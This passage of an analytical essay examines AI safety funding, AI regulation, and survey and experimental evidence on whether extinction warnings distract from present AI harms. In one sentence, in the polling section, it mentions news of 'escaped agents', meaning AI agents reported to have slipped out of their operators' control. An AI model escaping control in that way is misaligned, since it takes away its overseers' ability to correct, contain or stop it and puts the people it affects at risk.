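| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
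| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they include some money for other causes. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts only 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants under AI.

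The figures support O'Sullivan's claim that a small, wealthy group pays for much of this work. Coefficient, formerly called Open Philanthropy, provided more than 70 percent of the 2025 total, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also pays for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grants in 2026, and Tallinn pays for the other $34 million. The 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, more than half of them at Coefficient. A researcher whose proposal does not appeal to Coefficient's staff has few other funders of similar size to apply to.

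The figures give weaker support to the idea that AI companies are behind the funding. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. They were paying for this work before chatbots made the industry rich. Coefficient said in October that if it acquires shares by investing in AI companies, it will by default donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws and committees that can veto AI projects, and a company would not normally pay to have either imposed on itself.

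Industry funding is growing, though. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is about to become the second-largest funder on the list. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. The backers of FAR.AI, a research group, include a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped pay for a British government programme of alignment research worth more than £27 million. Researchers who depend on such money may hesitate to conclude that their donors should stop building AI.

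None of these figures shows that AI safety took money from work on present harm. If, to use invented numbers, funding for work on present harm rose from $100 million to $150 million while AI safety grew as in the table, the share going to present harm would fall from about 15 to 7.5 percent, but researchers would have 50 percent more to spend. Even a fall in the amount would not prove displacement. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, so if it gave less to AI safety it might spend the money on malaria rather than on audits of welfare offices. To show displacement, critics would need to find donors who had moved their support from work on present harm to AI safety.

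### What the laws contain

The timetable of the EU's AI Act may at first look like evidence that concern about advanced AI displaces action on existing harms. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce duties on developers of general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most powerful ones. The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as welfare and hiring now begin in December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first intended. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they begin in August 2028.

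Bareis and colleagues point out that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning of extinction from AI to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later the Commission put Yoshua Bengio in charge of one of the groups drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models.

Under the original timetable, the powers over general-purpose models and most of the duties for high-risk uses would have started on the same day in August 2026. When the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards were not ready and that member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for business, and none of these reasons concerns extinction.

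The official reasons for the delay may not be the real ones, but industry pressure for lighter rules would explain it at least as well as fear of superintelligence. The Act's earliest rules, which have applied since February 2025, also dealt with present harm by banning certain kinds of social scoring and some predictions of who will commit a crime. According to The National Law Review, the law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026. Records showing that officials had moved from working on high-risk standards to general-purpose models would be much better evidence of displacement than the dates.

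California's 2024 bill SB 1047, which legislators justified by extreme risk, would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made developers liable for some catastrophes. Bareis and colleagues treat it as a sign of the extinction account's influence and quote its reference to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. In OpenAI's letter, Jason Kwon, the executive who apologised to Australia's parliament two years later, argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

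Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, complaining that it singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings or for critical decisions. Critics of welfare algorithms make a similar point, but in this case the argument helped defeat a bill that the biggest companies did not want.

O'Sullivan could reply that companies like warnings that attract investors and dislike laws that cost them money. That is plausible, and it fits Gebru's complaint that they advertise superintelligence while lobbying to regulate themselves. But if so, companies benefit from talk of extreme risk without binding rules, so critics cannot assume that a law about extreme risk serves the industry, or that an argument about present uses works against it.

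### Does an interest make a warning false?

People can have selfish reasons to say something true. Smoke alarm companies benefit from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Critics commit it if they infer from the history of transhumanism or Moskovitz's wealth that superintelligence is harmless.

The source of a claim still matters when people have no other reason to believe it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then a laboratory warns that it is. If the laboratory would give this warning 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 10 percent of the time when it was not, she should raise her estimate to 50 percent. But if warnings attract investors, so that the laboratory would give one 80 percent of the time even when there was no danger, she should raise her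 estimate only to about 11 percent.

The laboratory's interest makes its warning almost useless as evidence, but gives her no reason to go below the 10 percent she started with. It also doesn't affect evidence she can check herself, such as Hugging Face's records of the July attack. Likewise, a supplier of welfare software would say its product was fair whether or not it was, so an official should learn little from that reassurance.

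### The reply that the dispute is about agendas

Many critics would say this misses their point. O'Sullivan writes that his proposals do not depend on whether AGI arrives. He wants citizens' assemblies to decide whether a city uses predictive policing, and workers to have a say in the software that manages them. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) also take long-term risks seriously in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but they argue that extreme positions weaken efforts to govern AI.

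This reply avoids the genetic fallacy. Whoever sets an agenda has power even if every danger on it is real, and it is reasonable to object when a few donors and company heads have so much influence over which dangers governments discuss. People who expect superintelligence also have reason to object, since they might not want those donors and executives to decide how much risk everyone else should take.

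But critics usually go further and say that the present agenda is wrong. Whether they are right depends partly on how great the danger is. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, $1.85 billion a year is little to spend on preventing it. If the chance is close to zero, most of the money would do more good elsewhere. A citizens' assembly dividing a budget between AI safety and audits of welfare offices would also need some estimate of that chance.

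## What surveys and experiments show about distraction

Critics of the current agenda often add that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harm. They can mean that individuals worry less about present harm after hearing these warnings, that the media and politicians give it less time, or that money and expertise move away from it. Researchers have tested the effect on individuals directly, but they know less about the effect on media and politics, and very little about the effect on money and expertise.

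### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

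Everyone then rated various outcomes. In the February study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each one. They realised that this question might mix up two judgements, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

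| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
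| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point and the rest not moving. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no headline had any effect.

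The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harm also went up, though only one of those increases is clearly larger than chance would explain. The exception is the May study, in which people who had read about extinction thought present harm would have a smaller impact. That looks like distraction, and the result only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

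The June study used the same question with more people and found no such fall. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so the headlines may have had a different effect in Britain.

In the June study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harm than catastrophe, and that present harm was more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

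### The limits of a single reading

The experiments assigned headlines to readers at random, so the headlines are the best explanation for any lasting difference between the groups. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the idea that a frightening story about extinction distracts readers from bias and lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about how years of such stories affect a society.

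The control group had already lived through the public warnings of 2023. If those warnings had made everyone less concerned about present harm, all four groups would have started from the same lower level, and the experiments would not have detected the drop. The experiments also showed people extra headlines, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction has less room for one about a benefit office.

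A person can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a regulator with twenty inspectors cannot send all of them to two places at once. Hoes made a careful claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the experiments but argues that concern about AI ethics has damaged the case for preventing extinction, because the word "safety" has become unpopular with the American administration. A commenter points out that even if extinction warnings do not reduce concern about present harm, warnings about present harm could still reduce concern about extinction. The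 post offers no experimental evidence for its complaint, just as the critics had none for theirs before 2025.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
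2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, and that they usually played risks down. They doubt that politicians have neglected present harm, since California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

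They also reject the second premise, because attention is not always a fixed quantity and rules for today's systems may reduce later risks. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might have developers clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues argue convincingly that critics have asserted causes without showing them, but less convincingly that the distraction isn't happening. A critic needs only one of the four effects to be real and distracting, and talk of extinction may have given already powerful executives more influence. Some of the evidence is also thin. Google's chief executive called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable", but this shows how a company responds to a scandal and is little evidence of which risks its lobbyists usually raise.

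Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. This gives him an interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the premises.

### Attention in the media and politics

Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence on attention largely from data that Grunewald collected in 2023. Google searches on AI ethics and related harms rose or held steady after the warnings that spring. If the warnings had drawn attention away from present harm, interest in subjects such as algorithmic bias should have fallen. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

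This is evidence against a collapse of interest, but not against a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so searches about bias might have risen even more without the warnings. Grunewald tried to allow for this interest and found little effect on most subjects, with copyright as a possible exception, but unmeasured influences could have distorted the result.

Critics can point to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk were related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. That may explain the choice, but ministers still spent less time on present harms.

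Other politicians have adopted the critics' argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from the House of Lords that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The near-term security risks it mentions include cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. A government could follow this advice fully and still ignore harm done by its own benefit offices. The article itself argues that neither side of the debate gives an adequate account of harm in the global South.

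In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the best-known warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm seems to have led people to search for regulation, which warnings of extinction had not done. But people search for what puzzles or upsets them, so searches are a poor guide to what editors print or parliaments debate.

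### Money and expertise

Early evidence on funding does not suggest that donors abandoned work on present harm. The Ford Foundation gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, raising its yearly support from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harm.

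Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change of mood in spring 2023 might not have affected grants by the end of that year. Funding for AI safety has since grown very quickly, but the funding studies do not show whether any of that money would otherwise have gone to work on present harm.

The evidence on whether concern about extreme risk draws experts away from other work is weaker still. A test would need researchers' career histories, as well as records of which subjects doctoral students gave up and how regulators divided their staff's time. A university could keep all its grants for research on bias and still lose its best applicants to better-paid work on extreme risk.

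Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once made a version of this claim, but the LessWrong post quotes him as saying that he "was wrong about the distraction argument". He changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. He thinks neither the opinions of individuals nor the work of advocacy coalitions that influence policy has suffered. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. His judgement carries some weight because he is a critic of the superintelligence account, but it is one person's reading of American politics.

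### What the public puts first

The polls of autumn 2026 followed months of news about escaped agents and extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which asked Americans about several possible consequences of AI. The shares who saw a "high risk" were:

- 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems
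- 65 percent for the loss of many jobs
- 62 percent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI
- 54 percent for greater economic inequality
- 33 percent for human extinction

Extinction seems a more common worry in answers to other questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. The two figures are compatible, because a person can be concerned about something without thinking the risk is high. Respondents were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In an October poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many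 said the same about protecting workers.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI and found that the wording changed the numbers but not the overall negative lean. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 percent chose it, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

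These polls make it unlikely that worry about extinction has replaced worry about present harm. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many Americans would have worried about jobs without the warnings about extinction.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random, from which the person picked the most and least compelling. Because people had to choose between messages, they couldn't rate them all highly.

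Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, those about inequality and mental health came near the bottom, and those about existential risk came last. The test measured what would move people to act, which may differ from what they think is most dangerous.

The organisations behind the test campaign on AI risk take extinction seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers. If campaigners follow that advice, fear of extinction will lead to more talk about present harm.

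This only partly reassures critics of existing institutions. None of the five risks in the ABC poll or the six themes in the message test concerns benefit offices, courts or borders, and messages about inequality, probably the closest theme, did badly. But corrupt officials came first, as they do every year, in the Chapman University survey of Americans' fears described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI harming the political process came third.

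### What experts put first

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read one another's reasons, and can change their answers.

When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent the centralisation of power, and 22.1 percent disinformation and influence. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities each got 21.6 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 percent, so even the leading risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance.

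The experts also estimated that, if nobody took further precautions, dangerous capabilities had a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and the centralisation of power an 18 percent chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is well short of extinction. Losses of between $100 million and $10 billion counted only as "severe". The roughly A$1.8 billion in debts that Australia unlawfully raised under Robodebt would fall in that lower band, so a ranking by catastrophe would tend to place a scandal of that size low.

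The experts' concern about the centralisation of power supports critics who blame the companies that own AI. It less directly supports the claim that harm lies in existing systems of governance, because the study defined this risk as power and resources becoming concentrated among those with access to powerful AI. A benefit office can harm its claimants using a cheap model, without gaining any new power.

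Some experts expressed the critics' view when answering a survey question about misconceptions in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One said the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought people wrongly expected catastrophe to come from rogue AI when it could come from slow structural harm. The paper includes only a selection of answers, so these do not show how common either view is.

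### A test of the institutional version

Critics can reply that this evidence doesn't address their main point, because institutions set agendas and ordinary people do not. A minister may fund a laboratory to study extreme risks while most voters worry about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They found that people in five countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, and they cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on subjects the public ranks low. If so, the people Hoes and Gilardi tested have the least influence on AI policy.

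The reply is reasonable, but it makes the distraction claim depend on evidence that critics have not yet produced. A field experiment could supply some of it. Researchers could recruit 200 government offices and legislative committees that deal with AI among other subjects. Half, chosen at random, would receive an accurate briefing on extinction from AI this year. The other half would receive an equally long briefing on something unrelated to AI this year and the extinction briefing next year. For twelve months, the researchers would record how each office or committee divided its working hours and how many audits or hearings it ordered.

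Suppose the offices that have not heard the warning spend 100 of every 1,000 hours on extreme risks from AI, 100 on present harm from AI and 800 on everything else. The warned offices spend 160 hours on extreme risks. If they spend 60 on present harm, the critics are right, because 40 of the 60 extra hours came from work on present harm. If they spend 110 on present harm and 730 on everything else, the warning has increased the time spent on both kinds of AI work and reduced the time spent on other subjects, such as housing.

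A study with more offices can detect a smaller fall in the hours spent on present harm. If those hours typically vary by about 40 from one office to another, a study of 200 offices would probably detect an average fall of 16 hours or more, while a study of 60 would probably miss a fall of less than about 29 hours.

A year-long experiment would still miss the slow effect that James O'Sullivan describes, in which donors build up a field of research and young people follow the money. To measure that effect, researchers could use the scores that some funders give to grant proposals. University departments that narrowly won a large grant for work on extreme risk should closely resemble those that narrowly missed one. Researchers could count the papers on present harm, and the new staff and doctoral students working on it, in both groups over several years. If those numbers fell only in the departments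 that won, critics would have good evidence that the money had drawn expertise away.
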